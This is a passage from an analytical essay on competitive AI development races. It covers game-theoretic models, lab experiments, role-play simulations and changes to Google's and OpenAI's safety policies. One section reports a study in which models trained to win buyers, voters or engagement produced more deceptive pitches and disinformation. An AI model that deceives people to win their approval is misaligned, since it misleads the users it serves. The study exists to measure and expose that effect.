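4. Those who refuse to race lose ground, or others replace them.
5. A developer with no close rival goes slower.

The rival explanations, ambition and ideology, predict something different. Ambition here means a leader's wish to be the person who builds the technology, and ideology means the conviction that building it soon, or building it oneself, is good for the world.

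| | Trap | Ambition | Ideology | Investor pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would developers rather all slow down?** | Yes | No, unless it preserves their lead | No, if they think delay costs lives | Managers might; investors only if it protects returns |
| **What does slowing alone cost?** | Standing, lost to rivals | The chance to be first | Time in which AI could do good | Funding, even if no rival gains |
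| **What if rivals credibly slow?** | Slows too | Presses its advantage | Keeps going | Keeps going while investors expect growth |
| **What happens to those who refuse to race?** | They lose ground or their jobs | Nothing need happen to them | Nothing need happen to them | Investors withhold money or replace the managers |
| **How fast does a developer go without a close rival?** | Slower | As fast as before | As fast as before | As fast, until revenue satisfies investors |

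The third prediction fits a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would take advantage of its rivals' restraint unless that restraint depended on its own. An ambitious developer would do the same, so a rival's one-sided pause is a poor way to tell the two apart. A better test is whether the developer accepts an enforceable agreement that binds it and all its rivals.

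The first prediction is easier to confirm from what executives say than from what they do. An executive risks nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did, as long as the others carry on. Supporting inspections of his own company would be riskier for him and therefore stronger evidence. Testing the second and fourth predictions requires a comparison, since a cautious company may lose ground simply because its products are worse. Even if caution turns out to put companies at little disadvantage, executives may sincerely have believed otherwise, and that belief would be enough to keep them racing.

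Some kinds of ambition and ideology would also fit the fifth prediction, although it looks like the cleanest way to separate the explanations. A leader who cares only about being first can relax when nobody is close behind. So can one who races because he trusts no other company to build AI safely. This second leader has no need to beat a rival he considers careful, but a trapped leader does, because a commercial competitor takes customers however careful it is.

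### When causes combine

Competition may put ambitious people in charge if boards and investors keep promoting the executives most eager to win. Their ambition is real, but removing one of them would change little because someone similar would take over. To detect this selection, a researcher would have to look at the cautious candidates who never got the job.

Ambition can also create a trap for others. Suppose four developers would each slow down if the other three did, and then a founder so ambitious that he will race no matter what takes over one of them. The other three are now trapped into racing as well, although their preferences haven't changed. Interviews with them would support the trap explanation, even though replacing the founder could end the race.

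Finally, pressure from rivals and pressure from investors may each be enough to keep a developer racing. Removing either one would then change nothing, and testing them one at a time would lead to the wrong conclusion that neither is a cause. Only the pace of a developer with patient owners and no close rival would show how much ambition or ideology contributes.

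## Mathematical models of developers who trade safety for speed

Whether a developer gains by dropping a precaution depends on how much the precaution slows it down, how much winning is worth, and who suffers if the AI goes wrong. Game theorists have built models that let them change these conditions one at a time. In each model, they assume certain payoffs and work out what developers who cared only about those payoffs would do.

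### Teams of unknown ability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, regardless of the losers' precautions.

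A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, that point closes a tenth of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all.

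Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, and if they all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival whose AI works with probability s, instead of losing to it, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is less safe by ε, so it expects to lose ε/n. At a Nash equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

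se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

The equilibrium level of safety is μ/(ne), because a team would gain by cutting precautions at any higher level and by adding some at any lower level. If μ is at least ne, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

| Spread of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
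| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 20% |

Extra teams add danger because a team gains the same advantage from cutting a precaution however many rivals it has, but runs the extra risk only if it wins. With four equal rivals, for example, it expects to win one time in five.

A developer can have a high enmity, e, without hating its rivals. A company that expects to go bankrupt if a rival wins would have a high e, and so would a founder who can't bear to come second. The model treats the two alike, so it can't help decide whether the trap or ambition better explains the race.

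### When knowing more makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about their capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take fewer precautions than strong ones. A disaster becomes likely when every team is weak, because even the winner has then chosen a low level of safety.

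If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Its payoff would then be slightly less than s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s is Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. When e is 1, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a disaster follows nine times out of ten.

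The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

In the first row, two teams that know nothing are completely safe. Once they know each other's capabilities, in three races out of four the leader's margin is less than 1 and the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing are the safest in every row, but the second row shows that public knowledge isn't always the most dangerous. More teams generally add danger, but the last two rows show an exception. When teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters a great deal, five teams are safer than two because it is less likely that all five are weak.

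These results depend on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) allows for luck and finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads almost guarantee victory. Otherwise public knowledge tends to make the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from teams that discover they are close. A later version, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), describes the same two effects for rival states. This matters for any plan to inspect developers, because checking whether they keep their promises may also reveal who is ahead.

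### Only some races are dilemmas

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers take either every precaution or none. The race lasts a certain number of rounds, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Developers also earn a smaller income each round. A safe developer pays a cost in every round. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves v times as fast, but loses everything with probability p. (The paper writes s for speed, but s already stands for safety here.) In the simulations, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more.

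The model averages each developer's payoff over the rounds it takes to finish, so winning sooner is worth more. When the prize is close and so large that nothing else matters, payoffs can be expressed as multiples of what a safe developer would earn per round by winning the whole prize. Two safe developers then get ½ each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)v/2 each. An unsafe developer competing against a safe one gets (1 − p)v, and the safe one gets nothing.

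Developers are better off if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe when ½ is more than (1 − p)v/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/v

But safety will not necessarily spread. A developer that thinks its opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by being safe only when ½ + 0 is more than (1 − p)v + (1 − p)v/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

Han and colleagues use the same condition to predict which behavior will usually take over the population. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe behavior spreads and developers are better off for it. Above 78 per cent, the risk is so great that safe behavior spreads without a rule. Between the two, unsafe behavior spreads even though it leaves all developers worse off, and a rule requiring precautions would make them better off only in this range.

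| Chance of disaster if unsafe | Both safe, each gets | Both unsafe, each gets | Unsafe one gets against safe | Safe one gets against unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Speed, to their benefit |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | Speed, to their loss |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 | Speed, to their loss |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | Safety |

When the risk is 60 per cent, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. Above 67 per cent, they form a trust dilemma, because a developer that is sure the other will be safe does better by being safe too. Two developers who both put the risk at 70 per cent could therefore keep each other safe with believable promises, while at 60 per cent they would need enforcement.

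Adding more developers raises the upper threshold until safety no longer spreads on its own at any level of risk. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

Han and colleagues find that speed is better for everyone below the lower threshold, but they count only the developers. In their main model, the worst outcome is that an unsafe developer loses its winnings. They obtain the same thresholds when the developers share the damage, but still leave out everyone outside the race. The model also favours speed because it counts payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers are less likely to collect the prize than two safe ones, but they reach it in two-thirds of the time. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, then, ignoring the cost of safety, they would do better to be safe at any level of risk.

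### Competition that rewards caution

If the prize is very distant, developers depend on the income from each round, and competition can favor safety. Take the values that Han and colleagues use in their simulations: each round's market is worth 4, safety costs 1, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Let there be an even chance in each round that someone catches an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing from that round. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, the average payoffs per round are:

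| | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer gets** | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| **Unsafe developer gets** | 0.96 | 1.20 |

A developer does better by being safe whatever its opponent does, because it takes the whole market whenever the opponent is caught being unsafe. Yet both would earn more if both were unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the developers end up more careful than they would like. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases, but a public that would suffer from a disaster might prefer that the developers stay in this trap.

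Caution is advantageous here only because others can detect carelessness and punish it before the race ends. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction without a formal model. It argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because this often also improves the product, but that they neglect research into catastrophic risks.

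*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds another way that competition can slow developers down. Two firms each choose whether to release an AI now or test it first and decide later. An early release wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If it proves unsafe, the firm can withdraw it. The firms use similar methods, so each learns something about its own product from what happens to the other's.

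A large reward for being first can lead both firms to release too early. In some cases each does so only because it expects the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by fear of missing out. But if testing reveals little and a rival's release would reveal a lot, each firm would rather let the other take the risk. For a given advantage from being first, the firms release too early when the risk that the technology is unsafe is relatively low. At higher risk they hold back more than would maximize their joint profit, and at still higher risk neither would release early even if they cooperated.

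Choi and colleagues treat the holding back as a distortion because it reduces the firms' joint profit. The public may benefit from it, though, and the paper shows that when a catastrophe would do society great harm, it is usually best if neither firm releases early. This reason for holding back disappears if the catastrophe can't be undone, because a firm gains nothing by letting its rival go first if the rival's mistake would destroy them both.

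### A disaster that nobody escapes

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

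In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit an AI firm whether or not it competed, so the firm may as well stay in the race and hope to win.

For example, suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of earning the firm that builds it 10 and a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 20. A firm with no rivals would expect to gain 6 and lose 8, so it wouldn't build AGI. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 8. A firm that joins the race with an even chance of winning expects a net loss of only 5.

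| Expected payoff to firm A | B stays out | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0 | −8 |
| **A races** | −2 | −5 |

This is a trust dilemma. Both firms would rather stay out together, but A should stay out only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 60 per cent. In the paper's model, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may therefore call for industry-wide rules out of self-interest.

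If B races, A expects to lose 8 to a catastrophe whether or not it races too, so the loss cancels when A compares its options. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model of the AGI race around this cancellation. A loss that fell only on the firm responsible would not cancel, so in this example a penalty of 15 on whoever causes the catastrophe would remove A's reason to join the race. But someone would have to collect the penalty beforehand if the catastrophe left nobody to pay or be paid.

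Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that limiting firms' resources can increase the risk of catastrophe. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they spend enough of the increase on safety to reduce the risk, but when the number of firms is above the critical number, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous, though it could make a crowded one safer. The model also gives some support to mergers and to a cautious public project.

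### Who stops first

Even if all firms want to stop, each still has to find out whether the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm that stops keeps its existing profits, but its rival's progress reduces them. The danger remains until both firms have stopped.

While the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from further progress, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. At higher risk, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The boundary is where the percentage increase in profits from further development equals the chance of disaster it carries. For example, a firm continues if another month of development would raise its profits by 3 per cent and carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If the figures are reversed, it is ready to stop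 if its rival does too. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond this boundary.

If each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each would prefer to stop second. If the delay is short, they go only slightly too far. If it is long, the first to stop loses ground for months to a rival that doesn't know it can stop, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium for both.

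Distrust has a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops, such as one run by an ambitious founder. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

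### Measuring the pressure to race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much each incentive contributes. In his model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes his main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. When the companies spend half their computing power on this research, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was jointly best for them, the race would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

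Safety spending alone would reduce the risk much less. If every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could still choose its own pace, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 per cent. If one company alone adopted the slower pace, that would also do little to reduce the risk, because its rivals would slow down only partway to that pace.

Gan finds that the companies would choose the slower pace without a rule if each published its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. Armstrong and colleagues find that close, well-informed rivals are the most dangerous. The two findings seem to conflict because the teams in Armstrong's model can still win by cutting precautions, while Gan's companies all advance together whatever any of them does. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep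 some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan's model gives a company three reasons to hurry. It gets its reward sooner, it bears only part of the danger it adds, and it improves its chance of winning the prize. The first two reasons are too weak to explain racing. A company moved by them alone would accept a month's delay to reduce the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by as little as 0.0075, and at the racing pace each further month of delay would reduce it by 0.083. Gan therefore attributes the rest of the hurry to the contest for the prize. He assumes that companies race, spending half their computing power on research, and calculates how strong the contest would have to be to produce that behavior. A founder's ambition or a belief in AI's benefits could also account for the rest, but the model includes neither.

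A model can show that developers with certain payoffs would be trapped, but finding out whether real developers have those payoffs takes evidence. Under the thresholds of Han and colleagues, if an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, a developer that puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent faces no dilemma, because it expects to do better in a race than if everyone were careful. A developer that puts the risk at 60 per cent would prefer everyone to be careful, but it still races.

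## Experiments and simulation games

Researchers can also stage a race, set its payoffs and watch what people do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the mathematical models.

### A race for a £2 prize

340 people completed the race online, in pairs. Each played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, every round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split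 the prize.

The winner's risk of a setback grew each time they skipped precautions by choosing Unsafe, as in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which uses the same basic model. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the pair, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half the maximum. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

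For a race of nine rounds, the rules imply these expected earnings for a player:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, two players do far better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and in a nine-round game it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Each player therefore has a strong reason to be slightly more reckless than the other, unless the other retaliates.

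From the second round on, players chose the Unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. A winner in the 90 per cent group who chose Unsafe at that rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but people did not. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how they played, but it made no detectable difference. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

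The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When a player's own last choice was Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival was associated with a rise in the chance of choosing Unsafe equivalent to going from even to about two in three. The preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a smaller effect, from an even chance to about 57 per cent, and this falls just short of statistical significance.

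The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. The estimated effect was reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, as those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of temperament, because people who keep choosing Unsafe tend to be ahead.

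The experiment shows that people will take a large risk in a race even when both players would earn more by being careful. It can't show how much of this risk-taking was caused by having a rival, since every participant had one. A group that developed the technology alone, with the same risks and rewards, would have provided the comparison. A programmed rival that acted safely or unsafely at random could show whether people really copy their rival's behavior.

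The 2026 experiment also does not test a shared disaster. Losing the race was safe, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues a catastrophe hits every firm, including those that stayed out. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which describes the project behind the experiment, notes that researchers had used paid experiments of this kind to study risks such as climate change, but never AI. The project was meant to study how people respond to regulation as well as to competition, and the description mentions rewards and safety agreements. The experiment includes neither rewards nor safety agreements, and in no group could players negotiate or punish each other. It therefore leaves open whether promises would have been enough to keep the players safe, as they can be in a trust dilemma.

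### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, players can negotiate, sign agreements and secretly break them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games, with 20 to 60 people each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The others usually had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

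Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses up to two actions, which can be almost anything from a recruitment drive to a cyberattack. Each also decides what its AI researchers will work on. A team can keep these choices secret, and all teams commit to them before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

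In the game, research unlocks increasingly powerful AI. The highest level would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often reach it on the same final turn, and each must roll to find out whether its system is safe. If any system is unsafe, the game ends badly.

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Their players told governments that safety was important, but often left their own safety work until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research program chose to cheat. The paper describes these frequencies only in words, so they can't be converted into rates of cooperation.

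No team in any game delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them. Some players agreed to pause before the final level, and those games often ended better, as did games in which the governments coordinated.

This result is suggestive because many of the players knew about the dangers of AI, and some worked on reducing them, but they still released the system when they were playing a company near the end of the race. Critch's account of multipolar failure predicts this kind of result, in which different people in the same position act similarly.

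But the players were also following the same rules, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote many of those rules to produce a race. The teams have conditions for winning. Technology advances faster than the designers thought most likely, and companies pull ahead of governments unless the governments act early. Teams are also asked in secret whether they will honor a treaty, which reminds them that they could cheat. The core rules hardly changed over the 43 games, so the results can't show which of them caused the racing. A designer could find out by removing the reward for finishing first from half the games, or by giving half the treaties an inspection system that detects all cheating.

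The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and are among the paper's authors. They filled in a standard record after only 17 of the 43 games, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories, knowingly or not. A player who releases a dangerous AI gets an exciting ending and suffers no real harm, whereas an executive who does so might die with everyone else. On the other hand, no player had billions of dollars or a career at stake, and those could push a real executive to go faster.

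### Training AI systems to win an audience

Competition can also affect how companies train the systems they sell. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which takes its title from Alexander's essay, tests whether AI systems become less honest when trained to win customers, votes or attention.

The experiment used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements from biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each of these three tasks had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

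El and Zou had a model write two messages from the same text. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing message and the model learned to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

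To measure harm, the researchers gave each message and the text it was based on to a larger model, GPT-4o, and asked whether the message was deceptive or otherwise harmful. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 88.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

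The first number in each pair is the trained model's margin above an even split when it competed against its untrained version. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time. The second is the relative change in the share of harmful messages, which can be large even when the share is small. Disinformation rose 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Deceptive marketing rose 14.0 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more pitches in every thousand.

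Only the third pair comes from a single trained model. The 6.3 per cent belongs to Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased its deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 per cent belongs to Llama after text feedback. In the second pair, the gain in votes is Llama's and the increase in disinformation is Qwen's. The full results for deception and disinformation match each gain with its own change in harm:

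| Task | Model and training | Contests won against untrained version | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
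| **Elections** | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| **Social media** | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
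| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Harm usually rose, but not always along with success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive without winning noticeably more customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts. Both increased for each model under each method. Populism was common from the start, and rejection fine-tuning raised it from 26.7 to 30.0 per cent of Qwen's statements. The paper acknowledges that it is debatable whether populism counts as harm, since it can express what voters really think.

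The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different audience, whose members were described by age, sex, income, education and type of home area instead of by a life story. The models again won more often after training. But harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, compared with 2 of 20 for the first audience. Deceptive marketing and populism still rose in every case, while election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The kind of audience therefore affects how much harm the training causes and which types.

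Real people, much like the simulated shoppers, preferred Llama's pitches after it was trained with text feedback. They chose the later pitch in 520 of 925 pairs, or 56.2 per cent. This confirms that the trained model sold better, but not that its extra deception was the reason, because the pitches may have improved in other ways and only a few were deceptive.

The experiment tests AI systems trained to please an audience, not companies deciding how fast to build them. The researchers made every decision a company would face, such as whether to train for sales and whether to accept the result. Competition was also limited, since each draft a model wrote in training competed only against another of its own drafts, and no rival adapted in response. A monopolist could use the same method to sell more, so training for approval causes the harm whether or not a competitor exists. Competition matters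 if it gives companies a stronger reason to train this way.

The importance of what customers can check does carry over to the AI race. The simulated shoppers saw the pitches but not the original product descriptions. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, and shoppers had no way of knowing that the description didn't mention this. El and Zou suggest that real users, who have other sources of information, might punish such inventions. This fits Alexander's point that competition protects customers only as far as they can tell what they are buying. Customers can return a watch case that isn't silicone, but they can't easily tell how carefully a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities.

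El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through OpenAI's paid service, but OpenAI rejected the job because it doesn't allow customers to train its models on such content. They found no similar barrier for sales or social media. They could still train Qwen and Llama to win votes.

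## Safety promises under competition

Frontier AI developers publish rules on how they will test their models and when they will hold them back. These rules provide evidence of whether competition forces developers to give up precautions. If it does, the rules should become looser when rivals catch up, or when developers expect rivals to.

### Google after ChatGPT

In its AI Principles of 2018, Google promised to be cautious and follow strong safety practices. It showed its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 but let only limited groups try it. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because a chatbot's mistakes could hurt Google's reputation more. A month later, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned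 to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and speed up ethical reviews of new products. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023.

Google hurried because ChatGPT threatened its search business. It had already had the technology for well over a year, which fits the prediction that a developer goes slower when it has no close rival. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and a monopolist that discovered this might have hurried too. Google's earlier caution may have had more to do with protecting its name and search income than with safety. Haste was also expensive. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard getting a fact wrong.

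### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the length of its safety tests from months to days. OpenAI had not published a promise about how long the tests would last. In an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, gives figures of six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for the testers of o3, which came out in April 2025. He blames competitive pressure from Google, Meta and xAI. The two figures may not be comparable, because the first seems to cover the whole evaluation of GPT-4 and the second only the time that testers had with o3.

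OpenAI gave a different reason, telling the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days later, OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. It would therefore rely more on automated tests, and experts would add slower "deep dives".

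Automation can shorten tests even without pressure from rivals. It helps less with dangers that nobody has yet learned to test for, and one tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI's answer also doesn't explain why it wanted to release models so often. The reason may be competition, or it may be that models had become easier to improve. Under the trap explanation, a developer who slows down alone loses standing. Supporting that explanation here would require an estimate of what OpenAI would have lost by testing o3 for another month.

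### The clause on careless rivals

The April 2025 update to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* changed a written promise. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises them during development as well.

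The update allows OpenAI to lower these safeguards if another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60 per cent of attempts to misuse its model, while OpenAI's stop 95 per cent. The clause could let OpenAI drop to 61 per cent, provided the overall risk barely rose. The risk would barely rise if most of the people OpenAI had been turning away could get the same help from the rival. If they couldn't, perhaps because the rival's model was less capable, OpenAI would have to keep its existing safeguards. If every developer adopted such a clause, the others could weaken their safeguards almost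 to the level of the least careful developer's, but none could use the clause to go lower.

OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that a careless rival would make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help. This is an argument about futility, whereas the trap explanation is about what a company loses by keeping a precaution, and the clause doesn't mention lost customers or a lost lead. The clause fits better with the prediction that developers are careful when their rivals are, but only partly, because it lets OpenAI relax when a rival is careless without obliging it to do more when a rival is more careful.

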